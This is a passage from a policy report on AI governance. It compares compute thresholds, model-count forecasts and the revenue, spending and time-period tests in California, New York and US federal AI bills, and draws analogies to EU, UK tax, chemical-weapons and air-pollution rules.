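Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. They started with the world's total AI compute and projected median growth of 4.1-fold a year. The growth figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they acknowledge are subjective. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

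Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, about 90 per cent of it typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, about 9 per cent to the next factor of ten down, and so on. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. Their program drew random models in each size range until it had used up that range's compute, and they ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the medians across these runs, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

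| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, all released by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, all released by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside its 90 per cent interval. This is limited support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The forecasts also cover only models notable enough for Epoch AI's database, so they probably undercount. But they could overcount the models the EU will regulate, since some Chinese models will never reach the European market.

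Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. Its median projection is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios give 10 and 80 for the start of 2027. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is only partly reassuring.

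These forecasts are hard to check because the most detailed public list, also from Epoch AI, includes nothing released after about mid-2025. It names 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might be. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 starts at 32, so the count reached it about six months early. The list has two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and adding Grok 4 brings the total to three. That is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2025 and well below the ten that Epoch AI projected.

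The shortfall could mean that very large runs are arriving more slowly than expected, or just that companies disclose less. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. For many others, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For 2026, the best available indication is the "tens of models" in Bertuzzi's April report, which is consistent with a forecast of about 32 new ones that year. No published count is good enough to confirm the figure of 77.

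A count of models also overstates the number of companies affected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the systemic-risk chapter of the EU's code of practice rests on the assumption that its duties will apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

The alternative is to index the threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that regulators update from one that moves by rule, for instance by always staying at a tenth of the largest model's compute. The EU chose a fixed value, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for updating it.

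Kumar and Manning sketch how the second kind could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator identifies the largest existing model. Any model trained during those three months is in scope if it is at least a tenth as large. The third row of the table shows the forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend.

The contrast with 165 models is smaller than it looks, because the fixed-threshold rows count every model ever released and the third row counts only one year's. Subtracting successive medians gives about 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as the moving threshold would cover. The moving threshold's yearly count is steady largely because the method gives the top size range about the same share of compute every year. From 2020 to 2023, the actual numbers of models within a factor of ten of the largest were 7, 19, 16 and 11.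 A regulator could plan for about 15 a year but would need to be able to handle twice that.

A threshold that moves with the largest model can also jump. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model at the start of 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of that would have been 5 × 10²⁴. In February xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the threshold would have risen ninefold at the next update. A new model the size of GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been well above the threshold before the update and below it afterwards, only because a competitor had released a larger model. Raising the threshold in line with the measured trend would avoid such jumps, but it would bring back the risk of using the wrong growth rate.

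Whether a threshold should rise depends on its purpose. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability should fall at the same rate. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to between 4 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴, while one that followed the largest runs at fivefold annual growth would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning accept that the case for a moving threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. Heim and Koessler add that society may become better at handling models of a given ability, which would justify a slower fall or even a rise. They would let regulators override an automatic rule and require them to review the threshold at least every couple of months.

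A moving threshold also requires someone to know the size of the largest run. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, but 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on the forum guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for newer models. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered by the first threshold but not the second, and could not find out which was right unless its competitors had to report their totals.

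## Choosing the period for a threshold that decides who is regulated

Laws and bills that single out the largest AI developers mostly measure size in money, because companies record their revenue and spending by date, while most of their compute totals stay private. To be covered, a company must usually have trained a very large model, with compute counted over that model's life, and must also have earned or spent enough within a stated period. Revenue or spending serves as a proxy for the developer's yearly compute, which none of these rules measures directly.

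### Size tests in laws and proposals

California's SB 53 regulates AI developers at two levels. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about serious incidents. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including revenue that doesn't come from AI. Large developers have extra duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

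The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute "in aggregate" to train such models. The total had no time limit and included only the final training run of each model, priced at average US cloud rates on the date the run started.

This lifetime total would have made little difference in practice. A model generally had to have a compute cost above $100 million to count as a frontier model, so a developer passed the aggregate test with its first one. The exception was a model distilled from a frontier model, which needed a compute cost of only $5 million. A company that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have passed the aggregate test with its seventeenth.

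Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's test of $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change reduces the number of large developers. A company that spent $150 million training a model but earned little would have been covered by the first version but would not have the extra duties under the second. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two states' laws have the same scope, except that New York requires some connection with the state and exempts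 academic research.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a longer period and two measures. It classes a frontier developer as "large" on the first day of each month if, over the preceding 36 months, the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for "very large" are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. A large developer must publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer must also hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety practices, with reports at least every six months.

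The sponsors changed the period shortly before introducing the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that defined a large developer by revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as California does. The bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July had the 36-month test instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic supporter, restates the new test without giving a reason for it. It also lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill is meant to override, so the 36-month test could replace the calendar-year one in both states. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of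 the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

Two proposals from outside government use a single year. Anthropic (2026), which would itself be in scope, proposes to cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It does not specify whether the year is a calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue for regulating companies instead of models, offer sample wording for a law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the prior calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

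A 2024 proposal from the US Commerce Department covered only current and planned activity. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* explains that companies would have reported quarterly if they were doing large-scale training or planned to begin within six months. The same applied to large computing clusters.

| Rule | Quantity | Period | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
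| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Gross revenue | Preceding calendar year | Over $500 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | Compute cost of final training runs | No limit | Over $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Revenue and AI development spending | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Revenue and AI development spending | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
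| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue or AI research spending | One year | Over $500 million or over $1 billion |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | AI research spending | Prior calendar year, or plans for the current one | Over $1 billion |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Training runs and clusters | Current activity and next six months | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁰ per second |

### How well money stands in for compute

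Revenue is the weaker stand-in. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before it has any customers. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, while a supermarket chain that trained a much smaller frontier model would count as large because of its grocery sales. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is far lower, at an average of about $17 million a year, but the start-up would still be out of scope because a developer must meet both the revenue test and a spending test. The start-up would be in scope under Anthropic's framework, which requires only one of the two, and under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording.

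Spending follows compute more closely. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion would rent enough chips for roughly 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending is broader than chip rental. It covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, apparently including salaries, but does not mention serving customers. This scope is close to the compromise suggested earlier for counting a developer's compute.

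The amount of compute that a dollar buys also changes. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising at the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a company that stays just under a fixed spending limit can use 3.3 times as much compute after three years. Anthropic would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, but this makes much less difference. At 3 per cent inflation, $500 million becomes about $580 million after five years.

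### One calendar year

A calendar year is the simplest period to administer. It usually matches a company's accounts, which auditors already check, and it fixes the company's status for the following twelve months. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the California Department of Technology must favour simple tests that outsiders can verify. Annual revenue is a simple test, but outsiders can verify it only for companies that publish accounts.

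A calendar-year revenue test can take effect months after a company passes the threshold. If a company's revenue for 2026 passes $500 million in March, the company does not count as large until 1 January 2027. If its sales are growing several-fold a year, it could be much bigger by then. Testing revenue over the preceding twelve months every month would reduce the delay to a few weeks.

For revenue, a calendar year has no other serious weakness, because subscriptions and fees come in fairly steadily. Training compute is used less evenly. Suppose a regulator imposed extra duties on any developer that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training in a calendar year, and a developer spread a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly from October to March. The table shows what the regulator would count if the developer did no other training.

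| Period | FLOP counted | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| First calendar year (October to December) | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Second calendar year (January to March) | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Twelve months before 1 February | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Twelve months before 1 April | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Twelve months before the next 1 January | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |

Under the calendar-year test, the developer is never in scope, and a run split evenly across the new year could use almost twice the limit without exceeding it in either year. Starting the regulatory year in July would bring the developer's run into scope but would create the same gap for a run from April to September. A rolling twelve-month total, tested monthly, puts the developer in scope from 1 February, two months before the run ends, until the end of December.

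SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem for individual models because they count a model's compute over its whole life. A law that counted compute per developer would face it, and any annual spending test faces a milder form, because the cost of a run can also be split across two years.

### Rolling windows and lumpy training

A rolling window has to be long enough to cover a whole training run. If the regulator tests monthly, a run can finish as much as a month before the next test, so a twelve-month window always covers runs of up to eleven months. That is two months longer than Epoch AI expects the longest runs to be around 2027.

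A longer window is needed to keep a developer in scope between runs. Suppose a developer starts a six-month run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP every fifteen months and does no other training. With a twelve-month window and a limit of 10²⁶, it comes into scope as each run ends, stays for seven months and then drops out for eight. It is out of scope throughout each later run, when a regulator might most want to know about its safety practices.

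To always contain at least one full run, a window must be at least as long as the time between the starts of consecutive runs plus the length of one run. For this developer, that is 15 + 6 = 21 months. A 36-month window is long enough for nine-month runs that start up to 27 months apart. A developer that trained one giant model every three years, also over nine months, would need a 45-month window.

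These examples probably exaggerate the problem for real companies. Final training runs account for only a minority of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so a count that includes experiments should be much smoother than one limited to final runs. Twelve months may well be enough for such a count, and the case for a longer window then depends more on stability than on lumpiness.

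A rolling window also requires more detailed records. A company has to record its compute or spending by month, and an auditor has to check the dates as well as the yearly totals. Whether the company is regulated can change in any month, which is harder to plan for than a status fixed every January.

### Several years

A company can reach a threshold based on several years' total spending without having one exceptional year. Suppose a developer spends $100 million, $300 million and $650 million over three successive calendar years. It never spends $1 billion in any twelve months, but on 1 January of year four its 36-month total is $1.05 billion, so it meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test. If it has also trained a frontier model and earned more than $50 million, it must publish a risk framework within 90 days, or within a year of the bill's enactment if that is later.

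An annual test might have covered the same company soon afterwards. If spending grows at the same rate in year four, to about $1.4 billion spread evenly over the months, a rolling twelve-month total reaches $1 billion by 1 July. A test of the preceding calendar year puts the company in scope on 1 January of year five. The 36-month total therefore covers the company six months to a year earlier, a modest gain that is typical when spending grows fast.

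Part of that gain comes from the dollar figure rather than the period. A company with steady spending meets a threshold of $1 billion over three years by spending about $333 million a year. A company whose spending quadruples each year meets it only when its latest year's spending reaches about $760 million, because its earlier years add little. The fast-growing company can therefore spend more than twice as much in its latest year as the steady one before the threshold applies to it. A drafter who is mainly worried about rapid growth might prefer an annual test with a lower figure.

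The longer window keeps a company in scope through a single year of low compute use, so the company and the regulator do not have to stop and restart audits, registrations and reporting. The drawback is that a company also stays in scope for longer after it has left large-scale development for good.

### Looking ahead

The weakness of all the backward-looking tests is that a newcomer can finish its first big run before the figures show anything. In the October-to-March example, even the rolling total stayed below the limit until late January, when the run was nearly two-thirds complete.

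The 2024 Commerce proposal dealt with this by proposing that companies report their plans. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly notices of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and of very large clusters, each covering the next six months, after which the department would send further questions. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the proposal raised the minimum networking speed for clusters from the executive order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. The department invited comments on how often companies should report. The proposal depended on the executive order, which has since been revoked.

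If companies report each quarter on the runs they plan for the next six months, a run planned at least six months in advance would normally appear in two successive reports before it starts, so the regulator could see whether the plan had grown or been delayed. If the reports looked ahead by less than the interval between them, a company could plan and begin a run without reporting it beforehand. The period they cover should therefore be at least as long as that interval, and preferably twice as long.

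Ball and Ramakrishnan make the threshold itself forward-looking by including what a company "plans to spend". A company with a $2 billion budget for its first year of development would be in scope from the start of that year. Plans are harder to verify than past spending, which an auditor can check against invoices, because managers may decide late or change their minds. Approved budgets and signed contracts for chips would be better evidence than a statement of intent. A company that understated its plans would only delay regulation by a year, because the test also counts past spending.

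### Leaving the scope of the rules

The choice of period matters more for exit rules than for entry rules, although entry rules get more attention. Suppose a company spends $1.8 billion on AI development, spread evenly over one year, then stops developing large models and spends $120 million a year on smaller projects. The table applies a $1 billion threshold in each case and, for simplicity, ignores revenue.

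| Test | In scope from | In scope until | Months in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding calendar year | 1 January, year 2 | 31 December, year 2 | 12 |
| Preceding calendar year, or plans for the current one | 1 January, year 1 | 31 December, year 2 | 24 |
| Preceding 12 months, tested monthly | 1 August, year 1 | 30 June, year 2 | 11 |
| Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | 1 August, year 1 | 31 August, year 4 | 37 |
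| Three-year average | Never | n/a | 0 |
| Lifetime total | 1 August, year 1 | No end | No limit |

In the first row, which has the oddest results, a test of the preceding calendar year covers the company only after its heavy spending is over. The 36-month total covers it from August of the first year, but continues to cover it for 32 months after it stops developing large models. A lifetime total would still cover it decades later.

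Slow exit wastes nearly three years of audits if the company has deleted its models, but it makes sense if millions of people still use a model the company trained in year one, because the risks continue after the spending stops. A revenue test handles continued use better, because a company with many paying customers will usually keep earning. A spending test could be paired with a rule that keeps a company in scope for as long as it deploys a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act already ties one duty to deployment by requiring a large developer to keep its audit reports for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

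Under the existing laws, only the size test, which is based on revenue, lets a developer shed duties. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, which remains true even if the company shrinks. Nelson Mullins likewise advises that a developer keeps its duties for a model even if its later compute use falls. A drop in revenue below $500 million therefore ends the duty to publish a risk framework but not the duty to report serious incidents. A provision of the original RAISE Act, since repealed, also made the buyer the large developer in the seller's place if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model.

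Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly test, a company stops being large on the first day of any month on which its total is too low. The rule for re-entry is less clear. The 90 days to prepare a framework run from when a developer "first qualifies", so a company that drops out and qualifies again two years later may get no preparation time. New York's framework duty has no preparation period even for a company that qualifies for the first time, but the calendar-year test gives some warning because the company can watch its revenue approach $500 million during the year before.

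A company whose total stays near the threshold could also repeatedly move in and out of scope. Drafters can prevent this by ending a company's duties only after it has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive tests, such as twelve monthly ones. This rule, combined with a twelve-month window, would release the company in the table at the end of May in year three. It would also keep a developer continuously in scope if it trains a new model every fifteen months, without counting spending from three years ago. The combination seems better than a 36-month total for most purposes, though no AI law or bill discussed here uses it.

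### Changing the threshold later

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company-based test will need updating much less often than a compute threshold for models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They also expect legislators without technical training to find company spending easier to follow. The evidence since they wrote in July 2025 is mixed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, some of it for serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in one recent quarter, or $1 billion about every nine days. A threshold of $1 billion a year no longer separates the leaders from companies far behind them, though it may still separate companies that can afford to train a frontier model from those that cannot. The list of leading companies has also changed less than their budgets.

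Existing laws leave it to legislators to change the definitions. California's technology department can only recommend new ones, and New York's S. 8828 requires a state office to publish a report each year, starting in 2028, with any recommended amendments. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official can raise, but not lower, the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts for both tiers. Reviews may be two years apart, and a new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so an update can take about two and a half years. If a company's spending grows three- to fourfold a year, it will be 16 to 32 times higher by then. The official could review the figures more often, but the bill does not require it.

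Allowing an official to raise thresholds but not lower them gives small companies some certainty, because an agency cannot start regulating them without a new law. It also fits the expectation that training budgets will keep growing. But the bill tells the official to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms. Such advances are a reason to lower a threshold, and the official could respond to them only by not raising it.

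Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar possibility perhaps the more concerning objection to their own approach. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies whose models have those abilities. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, but still think such a rule would be necessary for the risks that arise first at the largest developers.

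The FRONTIER Act's power to raise figures also does not extend to the 36-month period. If that period kept too many companies in scope for too long, the official could raise the dollar amounts, but this would also delay the entry of growing companies. Only Congress could shorten the period.

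## How other laws set the period for thresholds and exposure limits

Lawmakers have long set reference periods for company turnover, dangerous chemicals, air pollution, pensions and radiation, and they later changed several of them. None of these grows as fast as AI compute, so how each rule combines the years matters more here than how many years it covers. A rule can require a high figure in every year, in any one year or on average, and these tests give very different results for a fast-growing company.

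### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is presumptively a gatekeeper if it meets all of these tests:

- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
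- In the last financial year, that service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years.

The law uses a three-year period because it targets companies with an "entrenched and durable position". According to the preamble (Prighter's *Recital 21*), a company is likely to have such a position if it has served a very high number of users for at least three years. The period is therefore part of the test for such a position, and smoothing out uneven figures is at most a side benefit.

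The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a service to have enough users in each of three years, which delays its obligations. Once a company meets the Act's tests, it has two months to notify the European Commission, the Commission has 45 working days to designate it, and the company then has six months to comply. If a service first had enough users in 2023, its owner would qualify at the end of 2025 and might not have to comply until about November 2026.

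AI chatbots are roughly three years old. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act, notes that AI services reached the mass market shortly after the Act came into force in November 2022 and grew extremely fast. By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. The three-year test may only partly explain this, because a chatbot must also fit one of the Act's service categories and have enough business users.

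The Act also lets the Commission carry out a market investigation and then designate a company that falls short of the figures, including one that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future. In November 2025 the Commission opened such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and aimed to finish them within twelve months.

Leaving the gatekeeper rules can be much quicker than coming under them. The Commission must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years, but it can act sooner if the facts change substantially. In March 2024 Meta asked it to end the designation of Facebook's Marketplace, after taking steps to exclude business sellers. One year below the threshold was enough for the Commission to agree. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it ended the designation in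 April 2025 because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

A three-year test for compute would similarly separate companies that train large models every year from those that do so once. But a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer is entrenched. And a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year uses 16 times as much in its third year above the threshold as in its first.

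### Small firms in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) defines small and medium-sized enterprises, a category that many EU support programmes use. A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The figures come from the latest approved annual accounts. A firm loses its status only after exceeding a limit in two consecutive accounting periods.

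Suppose a firm has 240, 260, 240 and 260 staff in four successive years. Its status would change three times under a single-year test, but under the two-year rule it stays medium-sized throughout. A firm that grows from 200 staff to 260 and then 340 loses that status when it closes its accounts for the third year.

The preamble explains many features of the definition, such as why it uses both staff and money, but gives no reason for the two-year rule. The likely reason is stability. The drafting is also slightly careless, because the clause begins by covering firms that have "exceeded or fallen below" the limits but ends with a condition that mentions only exceeding them for two periods. The Commission later reused almost the same words in its definition of small mid-cap companies. A compute rule based on this one would be clearer if it stated the conditions for moving up and moving down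 separately.

New firms have no approved accounts, so they use an honest estimate made during the year. An AI start-up in its first year could estimate its compute in the same way.

The two-year rule is a working precedent for the previous section's suggestion that a developer should leave a law's scope only after several consecutive tests below the threshold. It is less suitable for deciding when a developer enters, because one whose compute use grows fourfold a year could be at four times the threshold by its second year above it. Drafters can avoid this by applying the rule only to developers that are leaving.

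### VAT registration in the UK

British businesses must register for value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, if their taxable sales meet either of two tests in *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* (1994). At the end of each month, a business adds up its taxable sales over the preceding year and must register if they exceed £90,000. It must also register if, at any time, it has reasonable grounds to expect taxable sales above £90,000 in the next 30 days alone. Both thresholds were still in force in May 2026, according to *HMRC reminds businesses to register for VAT* (2026), a notice from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body.

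Registration takes effect sooner under the 30-day test than under the yearly one. A business that passes the yearly limit has 30 days to tell the tax authority, which normally registers it from the end of the month after the one in which it passed the limit. Under the 30-day test, registration takes effect from the start of the 30 days. A new business that signs a £100,000 contract for delivery in its first month therefore has to charge VAT immediately, even though it had no sales in the preceding year.

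Temporary changes get special treatment:

- A business that passes the yearly limit because of one unusually large order can avoid registering if it satisfies the tax authority that its sales over the following year will not exceed £88,000.
- A registered business can leave on the same forecast. But it cannot use this route if its sales will be low only because it plans to stop trading, or to pause for 30 days or more.

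The rule about pauses would be useful for AI developers, which might do little large-scale training for several months between big runs.

The present rules replaced more complicated ones. Before 21 March 1990, businesses faced a three-monthly limit as well as a yearly one, and had to consider future as well as past turnover (*VAT Notice 700/11*, 2025). In that year's Budget speech, the Chancellor, John Major, complained that businesses had to "peer into the future" to see whether they might exceed the limits within the next year (Hansard, 1990). He announced a test based on turnover in the previous 12 months, which he said would bring certainty and simplicity. It would also let businesses register later, saving them £35 million in the first year and £75 million in the second.

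That saving was tax the government did not collect. The 30-day test limits the lost revenue because it still catches the largest sudden increases. If a compute rule made the same change, a developer could train large models without supervision during the delay.

A sharp threshold has drawbacks whatever its period. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, 2021) found in tax records that an unusual number of firms had turnover just below the VAT threshold, although almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Liu, Lockwood and Tam (*Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold Evidence for the UK*, 2024) found that turnover growth slows by about one percentage point a year as firms approach the threshold. The firms' costs follow a similar pattern, which suggests that the firms really do grow more slowly and are not just hiding sales.

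The VAT test that checks a yearly total every month closely resembles the rolling 12-month count of a developer's compute. The 30-day forward test fits less well, because a training run can last many months. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over six months uses less than 3 × 10²⁵ in its first 30 days, so a 30-day test set at 10²⁶ would miss it. Parliament and ministers have also been able to adjust the VAT limit slowly. It rose from £25,400 in 1990 to £90,000 in 2024. Compute growing fourfold a year would increase by the same proportion in 11 months.

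### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also requires governments to report on peaceful chemical plants. Its Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have some industrial uses but could also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a government to declare any site with a plant that produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount in any of the previous three calendar years, or is expected to do so in the next one. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. International inspectors visit sites that exceed ten times those amounts over the same periods.

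Suppose that in 2023 a site processes 150 kilograms of a chemical with a limit of 100 kilograms, and that it processes none afterwards. The government has to include the site in its declarations in 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the later ones report an amount of zero. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, corrected a footnote on one of its forms so that the instructions on such "nil declarations" comply with the treaty's three-year rule (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook 2013*, 2022).

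Governments must submit plans for the coming year at least 60 days before it begins. If a plant later plans an additional activity, the government has to declare it at least five days before it starts. Without the five-day rule, a plant that changed its plans in January could operate under the new ones for most of a year before anyone outside the country knew.

The annex does not explain the choice of three years, but the treaty seems to use longer periods for more dangerous activities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a site is subject to inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous calendar year or is expected to in the next. By contrast, governments must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946.

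Of these rules, this one is the closest to the problem of supervising AI training. Both involve an activity that has legitimate uses and that a site may carry out only occasionally, with the equipment and expertise remaining afterwards. The main difference is that a stock of chemicals runs out or can be destroyed under supervision, whereas a developer can copy a trained model and use it indefinitely. A three-year look-back period for past training might therefore be too short if the model is still in use.

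The treaty's "any of the previous three years" and the Digital Markets Act's "each of the last three" have opposite effects. The table shows a company's figure for its latest year, as a multiple of the threshold, when it first meets each type of test, assuming steady growth and accurate forecasts.

| Test | Growth of 20% a year | Fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the last three years, or the next one (chemical weapons) | 0.83 | 0.25 |
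| Latest year only | 1 | 1 |
| Three-year average | 1.19 | 2.3 |
| Two consecutive years (small firms) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Each of the last three years (Digital Markets Act) | 1.44 | 16 |

At 20 per cent growth, the choice of test hardly affects when a company comes into scope. At fourfold growth, a company is 64 times as large when it meets the last test as when it meets the first, although both tests refer to three past years. The chemical rule covers a company early only because it counts a forecast of the next year. Under that rule, looking back three years instead of one delays a company's exit but does not change when a growing company comes into scope, because its latest year is always its highest.

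### Air pollution from modified plants

Under a US program called New Source Review, large industrial plants must get a permit before they make a change that increases their air pollution. To measure an increase, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide which past years to use as the base period. *State of New York, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2005 federal appeals court ruling available on FindLaw, describes how that choice changed.

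Under EPA's 1980 rule, the baseline was a plant's average emissions over the two years before the change. A plant could use a different period if it convinced the permitting authority that the period was more representative of normal operation. In 2002 EPA let most plants choose any two consecutive years from the preceding ten, but power stations could look back only five years. EPA defended the ten-year span with an analysis of business cycles, since a plant that applies for a permit during a recession may recently have run well below its normal level.

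Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tonnes a year eight years ago and emits 600 now. It plans a change that will raise its emissions to 900. Under the 1980 rule, its baseline would normally be 600, so the change counts as an increase of 300 tonnes. Under the 2002 rule, the factory can choose a baseline of 1,000, so the same change counts as a decrease.

State governments and environmental groups challenged the 2002 rule as too lenient, while industry groups argued that other parts were too strict. The court upheld the ten-year choice as a permissible reading of the law. But it rejected a provision that excused plants from keeping emissions records if they saw no reasonable possibility that a change would require a permit, because EPA had not explained how it could enforce the law without those records. A rule that lets a company choose its base period, or forecast its own future use, depends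 heavily on the company keeping records that an inspector can check.

The ruling also describes an earlier dispute over whether to measure a rate or a total. A cement company wanted to replace kilns that ran 60 per cent of the time with a new one that would pollute less per hour. At full capacity, the new kiln would emit more per year than the old ones. An appeals court agreed with EPA that the company needed a permit. Industry groups later argued that only an increase in the hourly rate should count. A data centre that replaces its chips with more efficient ones raises a similar problem. It may use less electricity per operation but perform far more operations in a year, so a rule meant to control total use has to measure the total.

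Updating an AI model resembles changing a factory because the regulator must compare the result with what was there before. The European test for modified models, set at a third of the original compute, is one such comparison. Choosing the best years from a long record is of little use to a growing AI developer. If its compute use grows fourfold a year, its best two consecutive years are always the latest two. The choice helps companies whose use has fallen, because they could claim a baseline from when they were much larger.

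### Lifetime earnings in US Social Security

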